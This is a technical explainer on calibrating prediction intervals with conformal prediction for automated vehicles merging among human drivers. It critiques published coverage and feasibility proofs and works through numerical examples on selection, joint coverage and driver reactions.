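Exchangeability allows draws to depend on one another, as long as their order carries no information. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next.

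Suppose the K calibration drivers and the new driver are exchangeable. The network is fixed, so the same rule converts every driver into an error, and the K + 1 errors are exchangeable too. If we rank them by size, the new driver's error is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 ranks (ignoring ties). The interval contains the true arrival time exactly when the new error is among the q smallest, so

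P(|τ − μ| ≤ C) = q/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

With nine calibration drivers and ε = 0.1, C is the largest of the nine errors. The interval misses the new driver's arrival time only if that driver has the largest error of all ten, which has probability 1/10. With 500 calibration drivers, the probability of coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the errors or the shape of their distribution. But the calibration drivers must not be in the training data, because a network usually makes smaller errors on drivers it was fitted to.

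Bang and colleagues define exchangeability for only two drivers at a time, and their proof shows only that any two calibration drivers are exchangeable. This isn't enough to guarantee the coverage they claim. For example, suppose two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a third is the fractional part of their sum. Any two of the three are independent and exchangeable, but the third number is the largest with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. An interval calibrated on the first two would therefore cover the third with probability 50%, not the intended 67%. Assuming that all K + 1 trajectories are exchangeable together fixes this. Their starting assumption, which concerns the joint distribution of all drivers, points to this stronger condition.

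Whether exchangeability holds depends on how the drivers were chosen. Bang and colleagues pick calibration trajectories at random from a large collection. If the test trajectories come from the same random draw, exchangeability holds by construction. A driver the CAV meets next year was not in that collection, so exchangeability is an assumption for that driver, and part of the assumption is that people treat a CAV like any other car.

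### The test on 100 drivers

Bang and colleagues tested the calibrated intervals on 100 further trajectories. Across all time steps and merging points, the true arrival time was inside the interval 91.28% of the time, against a target of 90%.

The two decimal places overstate the test's precision. If each trajectory lasted 10 s, the test involved 250,000 comparisons between an interval and an arrival time. If these were independent, the standard error would be 0.06 percentage points. But a driver who is late at the fourth merging point is almost certainly late at the fifth, and a prediction hardly changes in 0.04 s. In the extreme case, each driver is either always inside the interval or always outside it, so the test has only 100 independent results and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. Drivers do move in and out of the interval as the prediction changes, so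 the actual standard error is probably somewhat lower.

With a standard error of 3 percentage points, the result is consistent with a true coverage from about 86% to 97%. This rules out a large error, such as intervals half as wide as they should be, but not a moderate one. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 test drivers.

Pooling also hides variation over time. The guarantee applies to each time step separately, but an average of 91.3% could also come from 95% coverage in the first half of the approach and 87.6% in the second, when the CAV has the least room to change its plan. Reporting coverage by time step and merging point would show whether it varies this way, even with the same 100 drivers.

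Coverage doesn't measure how useful the intervals are either. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a method that ignores the data and has exactly 90% coverage, because it returns an infinitely wide interval 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise. An assessor therefore also needs the widths of the intervals in seconds, which Bang and colleagues show only in plots of single examples.

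### The calibration set in hand

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they collected only one. If the 500 drivers in that set happened to be unusually predictable, C is too small for every merge the vehicle makes until someone recalibrates.

Theory gives the size of this effect. For independent drivers and errors without ties, the true coverage obtained from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters q and K + 1 − q, a result that both Angelopoulos and colleagues and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derive. Its standard deviation is approximately

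√(ε(1 − ε)/(K + 2)).

For K = 500 and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the true coverage across calibration sets is 1.3 percentage points. About one calibration set in fourteen would give a true coverage below 88%, and nearly half would give less than 90%.

An engineer who wants more assurance about their particular calibration set can choose a higher rank. Using the 462nd smallest error instead of the 451st gives a true coverage of at least 90% for 95 out of 100 calibration sets, but makes the interval slightly wider.

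This calculation assumes that drivers are independent, because exchangeability alone doesn't ensure that one calibration set is representative. Drivers in motorway recordings may not be independent, since cars in the same queue brake together. If the 500 drivers came in queues of ten and everyone in a queue had the same error, the set would be equivalent to about 50 independent drivers, and the standard deviation would be around 4 points.

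*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. At a 90% target, coverage then varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation just below 1 percentage point. But 1,000 cases are much too few for a safety target of ε = 0.001. With 999 trajectories, the failure rate averages 0.001 over calibration sets, but about one set in seven gives a rate above 0.002.

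### Trucks, aggressive drivers and the average

The guarantee is also an average over drivers. Suppose 90% of the vehicles on a motorway are cars and 10% are trucks. The network's errors are Gaussian in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.5 s for cars and 1.5 s for trucks, whose acceleration depends on a load that no sensor reports. With a very large calibration set, the shared bound C comes out at 0.97 s:

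| Vehicle | Share of traffic | Coverage with the shared C of 0.97 s | C needed for 90% coverage of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 90% | 95% | 0.82 s |
| Trucks | 10% | 48% | 2.47 s |
| All | 100% | 90% | |

Overall coverage exactly matches the target, but the intervals miss more than half of the trucks. A CAV that plans to follow a truck predicted at 10.0 s arrives at 13.47 s. About 26% of trucks arrive late enough to leave a gap of less than 2.5 s, compared with under 3% of cars.

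If a group makes up a share s of traffic, average coverage of 1 − ε ensures only that the group's own coverage is at least 1 − ε/s. When ε = 0.1, this minimum is 50% for a group that makes up 20% of drivers, and zero for a group of 10% or less. So if 5% of drivers speed up to close the gap whenever someone tries to merge, intervals with 90% average coverage could miss all of their arrival times.

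To protect people around trucks, the calibration has to treat trucks separately. Bang and colleagues note that a truck may not be exchangeable with a passenger car and suggest adding vehicle type to the variables that describe a driver. That isn't enough by itself, because a random mixture of cars and trucks is already exchangeable and the shared C already has 90% coverage for the mixture as a whole.

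Time steps can introduce a similar averaging error. Late in an approach, the faster drivers in the calibration set have already passed the merging point, so their arrival times are known almost exactly. Suppose half of the 500 drivers have passed, with errors near zero. The 451st smallest error overall is then the 201st smallest among the 250 still approaching, and coverage for drivers who are still approaching is only 80%. An implementation should therefore calibrate each time step using only vehicles that have not yet arrived.

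### Calibration by group, scenario and similarity

The simplest remedy is to sort the calibration drivers into groups and apply the rank formula within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − ε for every group. In the example, cars would get a margin of 0.82 s and trucks 2.47 s, which would make merging near cars slightly easier.

The method needs enough data in each group. Among 500 vehicles, about 50 would be trucks, and C would be the 46th smallest of their errors. The true coverage for trucks would then have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. For ε = 0.001, each group needs at least 999 trajectories, and recording that many trucks means recording about 10,000 vehicles. Dividing traffic by vehicle type, three levels of congestion, and wet or dry road makes 12 groups, which require at least 11,988 trajectories in total, and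 more if some groups are rarer than others.

The CAV must also identify a driver's group before predicting the arrival time. It can do this for trucks, but it can't measure aggression directly, so engineers have to substitute something measurable, such as speed or following distance. These substitutes will misclassify aggressive drivers who look calm until the last moment.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no useful method can make the stronger guarantee of 90% coverage for every possible combination of speeds and positions. For any exact traffic situation and any arrival time, even an absurd one like ten minutes, there is a conceivable population of drivers in which a tiny fraction face exactly that situation and always take that long. If the fraction is small enough, a calibration set of 500 will almost never include one of these drivers, so the method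 can't distinguish this population from an ordinary one. To guarantee 90% coverage in both populations, its interval for that situation must include ten minutes at least 90% of the time. Since the same reasoning applies to every arrival time, the interval must be infinitely wide with probability at least 90%. The proof applies when the inputs are continuous, as speeds and positions are.

In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrate separately for different kinds of driving scenario, using the real-world driving dataset nuPlan. They argue that merging zones, intersections and roundabouts produce different errors, so one pooled distribution fits none of them well. They measure errors along the road separately from errors across it. For a merge, this is more useful than a circle around the predicted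 position, because an error along the road translates directly into an error in arrival time. They also use a copula, a function that describes how errors at different time steps are related, because a vehicle behind its predicted position now will probably still be behind it at the next step.

The predictor produces several possible futures for each vehicle, and the calibration measures the error of whichever future turned out closest. So the guarantee covers the union of the intervals around all the futures. Suppose the predictor offers arrival times of 8.0 s and 11.0 s, with C = 0.5 s. The planner has to avoid both 7.5–8.5 s and 10.5–11.5 s. If it uses only the more likely future, the coverage is lower than stated.

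Localized calibration gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current one, without using fixed groups. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a different task, judging from a camera image whether a planned trajectory will lead to a collision within 2.5 s. A vision-language model scores each trajectory as safe or unsafe. The method then computes a local threshold, in which the weight of each calibration case falls exponentially with its distance from the current scene. This threshold has no guarantee of its own, so the method restores the guarantee by adding a correction calculated on a separate part of the calibration data. It calculates separate thresholds for safe and unsafe outcomes because collisions are rare and an average over all cases would mostly reflect the safe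 ones.

They tested two models on 15,321 simulated frames, of which 2,489 preceded a collision. The target was to flag 90% of the unsafe ones:

| Calibration | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Localized, same threshold for both outcomes | 67–71% | 12–15% |
| Separate thresholds, not localized | 78–81% | 28–30% |
| Separate thresholds and localized | 88–90% | 45–52% |

Separate calibration for each outcome (middle row) guarantees 90% coverage under exchangeability but reached only about 80%, probably because the test scenarios differed from those in the calibration set. Localization brought coverage back close to the target, but there is no theoretical guarantee that it will do so in the next unfamiliar scenario. It also made the monitor raise an alarm for about half of all safe plans, and a merging system that hesitated so often would be hard to use.

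The frames come from only 90 simulated episodes, so they have the same problem as Bang and colleagues' pooled time steps. Marques and colleagues compare their results with a confidence interval that assumes exchangeable cases, and acknowledge that this assumption might not hold in their experiments. Because there are fewer independent episodes than frames, the 88–90% figure is less certain than that interval suggests.

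A localized method might calibrate the arrival-time interval for a driver at 20 m/s mainly on recorded drivers with similar speeds and spacings. It would probably widen the interval in dense, irregular traffic and narrow it on an open road. But it needs a sensible measure of similarity, and the results of Marques and colleagues depended on how they set theirs.

### The cost of a poor model

An error in the model reduces the protection that Le and colleagues' Gaussian margins provide, as it did for the fourth driver in a queue, and nothing in the planner's output would reveal this.

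With conformal prediction, a poor model produces wider intervals. If a second network's errors are twice as large as the first's, C rises from 1.0 to 2.0 s. Average coverage stays at 90%, but the earliest the CAV can follow the human moves from 13.5 to 14.5 s. Even a network that always predicted 10.0 s would have valid intervals, but they would be so wide that the CAV could hardly ever merge. An engineer would notice this failure immediately because traffic would back up on the ramp.

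The Gaussian approach can adapt to one driver after 20 observations, whereas the basic conformal interval has the same width for everyone. The Gaussian is also symmetric, with half the misses on each side, which is why an interval with 90% coverage was enough to give 95% protection to a CAV that goes second. The conformal guarantee limits only the total rate of misses. If the network tends to predict arrivals too early, nearly all of the 10% could be late arrivals. Engineers can get a separate bound for late arrivals by sorting the signed errors τ − μ instead of their absolute values.

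The two approaches can also be combined. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage holds for any measure of error fixed before calibration, and they consider the choice of measure the most important decision in the procedure. Engineers can divide each error by the standard deviation that a Gaussian model predicts for that driver. The calibrated C is then a multiplier that replaces z. If the Gaussian model were right, 90% coverage would give a multiplier of 1.645. If the model left out the factor of 1.22 for every driver, calibration would give about 2.0, correcting the mistake even if no one had noticed it. If the model left out the growth of errors along a queue, calibration would correct for it only on average. The first driver would get too much margin and the fourth too little, unless the engineers also calibrated separately for each place in the queue.

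## From one calibrated prediction to a safe merge

A calibrated interval covers one driver's arrival time at one merging point, predicted at one moment. A merge usually involves several drivers, a choice of merging points and many rounds of planning. Bang and colleagues extend the 90% guarantee from the interval to the whole manoeuvre, but some steps in their argument need a stronger guarantee than their calibration provides.

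### The constraint for one driver

At each time step, their planner searches for the earliest merging time T that respects the CAV's speed and acceleration limits and satisfies

|μ − T| ≥ g + C,

where μ is the driver's predicted arrival time and C is the half-width of the calibrated interval. The proof takes one line. The true gap can't be smaller than the predicted gap minus the prediction error:

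|T − τ| ≥ |T − μ| − |τ − μ|.

The interval contains the true arrival time with probability at least 1 − ε. When it does, the error is at most C, so the gap is at least (g + C) − C = g. With μ = 10.0 s, g = 2.5 s and C = 1.0 s, a CAV that goes second arrives at 13.5 s or later and keeps the required gap at least 90% of the time.

The planner can choose T after seeing μ, because the inequality holds for every T at once. The failure rate is usually below 10%, because when the CAV goes second, a driver who arrives earlier than predicted only widens the gap.

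### Several drivers at once

Bang and colleagues impose the constraint for every HDV in the control zone and state that the gap to all of them then holds with probability at least 1 − ε. This doesn't follow in general. Suppose there are three HDVs and each interval misses in 10% of approaches. If the misses never coincide, all three intervals are right in only 70% of approaches. If the misses are independent, the figure is 0.9³, or about 73%. It stays at 90% only if the three intervals always miss together. Calibrating each interval separately doesn't control how often the misses coincide, so it guarantees only 70% for three HDVs and 0% for ten.

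The simplest remedy uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To cover all three drivers with 90% probability, engineers give each interval a failure probability of ε/3, where ε = 0.1. With 500 calibration drivers, C becomes the 485th smallest error instead of the 451st. If the errors are Gaussian, C grows from 1.0 s to 1.29 s. The method also needs three times as much data when ε is small, at least 2,999 trajectories for ε = 0.001.

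The alternative is to calibrate on whole scenes. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) describe a version that takes one number from each recorded scene, the largest prediction error among all the moving agents. The usual rank formula then gives a C that covers all the agents in a new scene at once. If the drivers' errors are independent, this C is again about 1.29 s, so the union bound adds almost no unnecessary margin. If drivers in a queue tend to be late together, the largest error is hardly bigger than a typical one, and C stays closer to 1.0 s.

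Scene calibration uses up data faster, because 500 drivers in groups of three make only 166 scenes. Scenes with more vehicles also tend to have larger maximum errors. If C is calibrated on a mixture of quiet and busy scenes, it will therefore cover the busy ones less often than stated.

### The two cars at the gap

On a single lane without overtaking, cars pass the merging point in order. If a CAV merges between drivers A and B, everyone ahead of A arrives before A, and everyone behind B arrives after B. The CAV therefore keeps a safe gap to every driver as long as A doesn't arrive too late and B doesn't arrive too early.

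This makes the joint claim hold in one important case. Suppose 10% of drivers arrive outside their intervals, with 7% of all drivers late and 3% early. Then A has a 7% chance of being late and B has a 3% chance of being early, so the merge fails at most 10% of the time. This limit is the same however the 10% divides between late and early. The argument requires A and B to have the same distribution of errors and the same C, which Bang and colleagues' method provides under exchangeability.

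It also requires the CAV to choose the gap between A and B before receiving the predictions. In practice, a CAV facing three HDVs has four possible places to merge and uses the predictions to choose among them. It is more likely to choose the gap between A and B when the predicted arrival time is too early for A and too late for B, because these errors make the gap look wider than it is.

A planner that considers only two cars also has no protection against a third car that changes lanes into the gap. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) measured how much ignoring obstacles can lower a planner's success rate. Their planner applies a union bound over obstacles and future time steps together. When computing time runs short, it drops the obstacles with the lowest estimated risk, and the guarantee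 no longer covers them. In simulations with 40 moving obstacles, a planner using only their slower, more accurate predictor reached its goal without a collision in 97.4% of episodes when it had 60 ms per cycle for predictions. With 30 ms, it had to drop many more obstacles, and the success rate fell to 71.0%.

### Choosing the merging point after seeing the predictions

The planner chooses whichever of the ten candidate merging points allows the earliest merge, and a point may look best because its prediction is wrong. Bang and colleagues argue that a separate interval for each point is sufficient because the CAV merges at only one of them. They consider this an advantage over methods that cover a complete trajectory, since it allows narrower intervals. Their argument would be correct if the CAV chose the point without using the predictions.

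Suppose the CAV plans to follow a driver and can choose between two points. In 10 of every 100 approaches, the network predicts that the driver will pass the first point 2 s earlier than they actually do. In 10 other approaches, it makes the same error at the second point. The interval for each point is therefore right in 90 of 100 approaches. But each error makes a point look free 2 s too soon, so the planner is more likely to choose that point. If it always does, it relies on a wrong interval in 20 of 100 approaches.

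The table shows how often the interval at the chosen point is wrong if each interval is wrong 10% of the time and the planner picks a wrong interval whenever one exists.

| Misses at different points | Two points | Ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 10% | 10% |
| Are independent | 19% | 65% |
| Never occur together | 20% | 100% |

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) uses the bottom row as its worst case. One of K prediction sets, picked at random, is empty, and the others contain every possible outcome. Each set contains the true outcome with probability 1 − 1/K, but a rule that selects the smallest set is always wrong because it always picks the empty one.

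Real merging points are probably closer to the top row. A driver who slows down will be late at all ten points, so a miss at one point usually comes with misses at others. But the network has a separate output module for each point, and these can make different errors. Bang and colleagues' test averaged coverage over all the points. Measuring coverage only at the points the planner chose would show how much selection matters.

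A union bound over the points fixes the problem but requires a larger margin. With ε/10 for each point, C is the 496th smallest of 500 errors, or 1.57 s if the errors are Gaussian. Hegazy and colleagues prove that calibrating after the selection, a less conservative method, also works. Engineers run the full planner on each calibration case, record the error at the point it chooses and apply the rank formula to those errors. The selection rule must not depend on the calibration data, so a planner that uses C to choose its point needs two sets, one for the provisional margins and one for the final calibration. In Hegazy and colleagues' experiments on standard datasets, this method gave the narrowest intervals, and coverage stayed close to the 90% target.

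*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same idea to driving. Its planner generates 15 candidate trajectories covering the next 4 s and selects one. The calibration score is how much the planner overestimated the clearance between its car and other road users on the selected trajectory. Subtracting the calibrated correction from a new estimate gives a lower bound on the true clearance, and the trajectory receives a certificate if this bound is at least zero.

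The evaluation used 300 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. When the planner estimated clearance from a single predicted future, the correction was 1.43 m for ε = 0.1 and 3.66 m for ε = 0.05, and the share of trajectories with a certificate fell from 68.7% to 40.7%. When it averaged the worst 10% of many sampled futures, the corrections were 0.03 m and 0.24 m, because this estimate is already conservative, and at least 84% of trajectories received a certificate. For ε = 0.1, the true clearance was above its bound in 93.3% to 96.7% of the test drives.

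### Merging only when a gap looks open

A CAV merges only when the predicted gap looks large enough, which is also a form of selection. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why this selection breaks the guarantee. A rule picks the new case, but the calibration set contains all past cases, including those the rule would have rejected, so the new case is no longer exchangeable with them.

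Suppose ε = 0.1 and the planner finds an acceptable gap in 20% of approaches. The guarantee allows wrong intervals in 10% of all approaches, and these could all be approaches where the planner accepts the gap. Half of the CAV's merges could then rely on a wrong interval. A passenger would want coverage among the cases the planner acts on, which *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines as coverage conditional on selection.

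Calibrating the whole planner doesn't automatically limit the share of certified trajectories that are unsafe. Chang and Ahmed point out that their theorem limits only the probability that a trajectory is both certified and unsafe. With ε = 0.05 and 40.7% of trajectories certified, the theorem would allow up to 12% of the certified ones to be unsafe. In the test, one of about 61 certified trajectories was unsafe, which is much lower than the permitted rate.

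The planner can also choose the failure probability. For future work, Bang and colleagues suggest optimising confidence levels dynamically, which would let a CAV accept a narrower margin near the end of the ramp. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) shows that choosing a robustness level after inspecting the estimated trade-offs can make the error estimates too low. As before, the remedy is to split the data, choosing the level on one part and estimating its failure rate on the other.

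### Many planning moments

Even with one driver and one fixed merging point, the guarantee applies separately at each planning moment. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, write the two possible guarantees side by side. In the notation used here, they are

P(|τ − μ(t)| ≤ C(t)) ≥ 1 − ε for each t separately,

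P(|τ − μ(t)| ≤ C(t) for all t) ≥ 1 − ε.

Only the second covers the whole approach.

The final gap depends on the last plan the CAV makes before committing to the merge. If the CAV always committed at a fixed moment, coverage at that moment would be enough. But a planner that commits when the prediction looks favourable is selecting among moments, just as it selects among merging points. Coverage that holds jointly over all moments removes this problem.

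A union bound is a poor way to cover every planning moment at once. The 10-second approach has 250 of them, so with ε = 0.1 each interval could have an error probability of at most ε/250 = 0.0004, which requires at least 2,499 calibration trajectories. The next table shows how the requirements accumulate for the same ε and 500 calibration drivers, assuming Gaussian errors scaled so that C is 1.0 s for a single interval.

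| Covered together | ε per interval | Rank among 500 errors | C | Earliest T behind a driver predicted at 10.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver, one point, one moment | 0.1 | 451 | 1.00 s | 13.50 s |
| Three drivers | 0.033 | 485 | 1.29 s | 13.79 s |
| Three drivers, ten points | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.78 s | 14.28 s |
| Three drivers, ten points, 250 moments | 0.000013 | needs 74,999 drivers | 2.65 s | 15.15 s |

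Lindemann and colleagues used a union bound over time and ran into both difficulties. In a simulation of three pedestrians over 20 time steps, their regions contained the full trajectories in 498 of 500 tests, although the target was only 95%. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection for 60 time steps, but they calculated the regions for a 30-step guarantee because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories.

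The maximum error works better here too. For each calibration driver k, engineers calculate

S_k = max over t of |τ_k − μ_k(t)| / s(t),

where s(t) is the typical size of the error at time t, estimated from the training data. They take the q-th smallest of these scores and multiply it by s(t) to get C(t). A new driver whose score is below this threshold stays inside the interval at every moment, and the rank argument ensures that this happens with probability at least 1 − ε. The maximum can include merging points and drivers as well, with one score per recorded scene. The planner is then free to choose any point, gap and moment.

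Without the scaling, the largest errors would set the width everywhere. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) makes this point about forecasts that get worse further into the future, where an unscaled maximum makes the early regions too wide. Arrival-time errors instead shrink during the approach. If the typical error is 1.0 s at the start and 0.2 s near the end, an unscaled maximum would give the CAV a margin sized for the start of the approach just as it was about to merge.

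The faster the errors change, the more the width increases. Predictions 0.04 s apart are nearly identical, so 250 moments might count as about five independent ones. In that case, C would rise from 1.0 s to roughly 1.4 s. The union bound doesn't account for this similarity, so with Gaussian errors it gives 2.15 s over 250 moments.

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians. With a 90% target, the maximum-score regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories and the union-bound regions contained 984. The paper concludes that the maximum-score regions are tighter. But with 610 calibration trajectories, a maximum-score method should contain about 900 of the 1,000, with a standard deviation of around 15, so 973 is almost five standard deviations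 too high. The test trajectories may have been easier to predict than the calibration ones, or the count may have included fewer predictions than the calibration did.

Chang and Ahmed extend the maximum to a whole driving session. Each session gets one score, the largest overestimate of clearance at any planning moment, and the theorem then covers all planning moments in a new session jointly. Moments within a session can depend on each other in any way, since only the sessions need to be exchangeable. Here ε is the failure probability per session, which is much stricter than the same ε per merge if a session includes twenty merges. The correction grows with session length because a longer session has more chances for a large error.

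Their experiment used only one planning moment per session, so the maximum was always over a single number. The corrections of 0.03 m to 3.66 m therefore don't include the extra correction needed for repeated planning. They also tried the planner in a closed-loop simulation, where each decision affects what happens next, but with an uncalibrated safety threshold. They say their theorem doesn't cover this use.

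### When a safe plan stops being safe

A planner also needs recursive feasibility, meaning that a safe plan now ensures there will be one at the next step. Bang and colleagues claim this under one condition, that the interval never widens. Their proof starts from a merging time T that satisfies the constraint at time t. If C(t + 1) ≤ C(t), then

|μ(t) − T| ≥ g + C(t) ≥ g + C(t + 1),

and they conclude that T satisfies the constraint at time t + 1. But that constraint contains the new prediction μ(t + 1), while the proof still uses the old one. The conclusion is valid if the prediction stays the same.

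In the running example, T = 13.5 s just meets the constraint when μ = 10.0 s and C = 1.0 s, because T − μ = 3.5 s equals g + C. Suppose the next prediction is 10.6 s and C has fallen to 0.8 s. T − μ is now 2.9 s, but the constraint requires 3.3 s. Although the interval became narrower, its upper end moved from 11.0 s to 11.4 s, so the CAV can't arrive before 13.9 s. The correct condition is that μ + C never increases for a CAV that goes second, and that μ − C never decreases for one that goes first.

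One repair is to keep the old interval as well as the new one. If the driver will arrive between 9.0 s and 11.0 s, and also between 9.8 s and 11.4 s, the arrival must be between 9.8 s and 11.0 s. The original plan of 13.5 s is still safe. Stamouli and colleagues' planner accepts a plan if it satisfies the constraint for at least one interval calculated so far. The forbidden region can then only shrink, so a plan that was safe at the start remains acceptable. In a simulated example, a planner that used only the latest intervals had no valid plan after its destination changed from safe at step 0 to unsafe at step 2. A planner that also kept the earlier intervals reached the destination.

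Nesting requires every interval to contain the true arrival time, so it depends on the stronger guarantee for the whole approach. With separate 90% intervals, the overlap of two is only guaranteed to contain the true arrival time 80% of the time.

Applying the rule literally can also be dangerous. Suppose a third prediction gives an interval from 11.2 s to 11.8 s, which doesn't overlap the first. At least one interval must be wrong, but the rule still accepts T = 13.5 s because it satisfies the first constraint. If the driver arrives at 11.5 s, the gap is 2.0 s, which is one of the failures the formal guarantee permits. A practical planner should treat intervals that don't overlap as a warning and stop relying on the old one.

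Lindemann and colleagues assume feasibility in their theorem instead of proving it. In their car simulation, they added slack variables, which let the planner violate a constraint for a penalty when no plan satisfies all of them. The planner can then still return a plan, but the safety proof does not apply at a step where the planner uses the slack to reduce the margin.

Another repair is to reserve an escape plan, such as braking to a stop before the ramp ends, and to proceed only while that plan remains available. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, do this for a simulated four-legged robot near objects that might fall or collapse. They calibrate the predictions over all objects and times together. Because good coverage doesn't ensure that the robot has a feasible response, a separate filter changes the robot's commands when needed to keep a prescribed backup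 manoeuvre possible. The robot stayed safe in 99.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for a backup filter that used only the objects' current positions. Both versions had a backup manoeuvre, so the comparison is stronger evidence for using predictions than for reserving an escape plan.

Bang and colleagues mention a similar fallback, in which the CAV can slow down and let all the HDVs pass if no new ones enter the control zone. But their model gives the CAV a minimum speed above zero, so it can't wait indefinitely. At a minimum speed of 10 m/s, for example, a CAV 200 m from the last merging point has to arrive within 20 s, and on a busy motorway new drivers will have entered by then. If the CAV is allowed to stop, it needs 50 m to do so from 20 m/s when braking at 4 m/s². Once it is closer than that to the end of the ramp, it can no longer stop in time, and a late change in the prediction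 can leave it without a safe plan.

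## When human drivers react to the automated vehicle

The guarantees so far require the drivers a CAV meets to be exchangeable with the drivers in the calibration set. But a safety margin changes the CAV's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into a trajectory. Human drivers react to the new trajectories, so the prediction errors differ from those engineers used to calibrate the margin. This change, called policy-induced shift, can happen even when the road, weather and drivers stay the same.

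### A margin that goes out of date

Suppose one driver is predicted to arrive at 10.0 s and the next at 17.0 s, and engineers have calibrated C = 1.0 s on recordings of people merging among people. The CAV must arrive at least 3.5 s after the first predicted time and at least 3.5 s before the second, so it can only arrive at 13.5 s. A person would probably have merged sooner. The second driver now sees a long empty stretch of road and a car hanging back beside it. Suppose one in five drivers in this position speeds up and arrives 1.5 s earlier than they otherwise would. If the original errors were Gaussian, the gap to the second driver is now too short in 20% of merges instead of 5%.

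The engineers record these merges and recalibrate. The margin for the driver behind rises from 1.0 s to about 1.6 s, so the two drivers must be at least 7.6 s apart before the CAV can merge between them. The CAV now passes up the 7.0 s gap and waits longer on the ramp. If the longer wait leads two in five drivers to close up, the new interval covers only about 82% of drivers, and 90% coverage would require a margin of 1.9 s. Each calibration was correct for the merges it was based on, but became out of date once the CAV used it.

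Drivers may also react by leaving a hesitant CAV more room. The old margin then becomes wider than necessary, and the CAV misses gaps it could have used safely.

### Whether drivers treat a CAV like any other car

Bang and colleagues handle this problem by assuming that drivers react to merging vehicles but don't distinguish a CAV from an HDV. If so, recordings of merges between human-driven vehicles would also show how drivers respond to a CAV.

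Even if the assumption is true, it isn't enough to prove exchangeability. A driver who treats all cars alike still responds to what the merging car does, and a CAV with a safety margin doesn't merge like a person. The proof derives a driver's arrival time only from the driver's starting state and random impulses, but in the paper's own model the driver also responds at every step to the merging vehicle's position and speed. The proof therefore also needs the CAV's trajectories to be exchangeable with those of the merging vehicles in the recordings.

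Some evidence also goes against the assumption itself. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings by Waymo's automated cars to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of the Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 m ahead of a human. Drivers also cut in at higher speeds ahead of the Waymo car, but the difference in gaps remained among cut-ins at similar speeds (7.51 m against 9.25 m). Gaps under 5 m, however, were less common ahead of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%).

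Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit a car they expect to give way, while others have learned that it brakes reliably. The data can't distinguish these explanations. They also include only the gaps that drivers accepted, so part of the difference may come from which gaps were available, since an automated car keeps different distances from the car in front. The reason matters little for the guarantee, because in any case a margin calibrated on one set of gaps may not suit the other. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 m, but this would change how the car drives, and drivers might respond to that too.

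Bang and colleagues' simulation does include drivers who react to the CAV. It uses the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula, with an added term:

acceleration = u_IDM − ρ exp(−αΔp²)

Here u_IDM is the model's usual acceleration, Δp is the distance along the road between the driver and the CAV, α sets how quickly the effect fades with distance, and ρ is the driver's "altruism", which is zero for a driver who ignores the CAV. With ρ = 2 m/s² and α = 0.01 per square metre, the driver accelerates by 2 m/s² less when level with the CAV, 0.74 m/s² less at 10 m and 0.04 m/s² less at 20 m.

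Two runs had different initial speeds and altruism levels. In one, the CAV tried to merge between the first two human drivers but ended up behind the second. In the other, it merged ahead of the second driver. The runs show that the planner can change its plan when drivers respond differently, but two runs are too few to measure how often the intervals contain the arrival times or how often the gap fails. The coverage test on 100 drivers used recorded traffic, in which the planner controlled no vehicle.

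The simulated reactions are also mild. Because ρ is never negative, the added term can only slow a driver down, so no driver speeds up to block the CAV. The reaction changes smoothly with distance and, because the formula squares Δp, is equally strong at a given distance whether the CAV is ahead or behind. Bang and colleagues retrained and recalibrated the network on 3,000 simulated trajectories for each task, but they don't say how the merging vehicle drove in them. A useful further test would calibrate with one CAV policy and measure coverage with another.

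### Entries that human drivers rarely make

The roundabout experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how far a CAV's behaviour can be from anything in human recordings. Their simulated CAVs had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle that was 1.39 s away, while human drivers had the same chance at 3.89 s. The CAVs stopped before entering in 2.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the humans, and about 90% of the time the CAVs saved came before the merge point.

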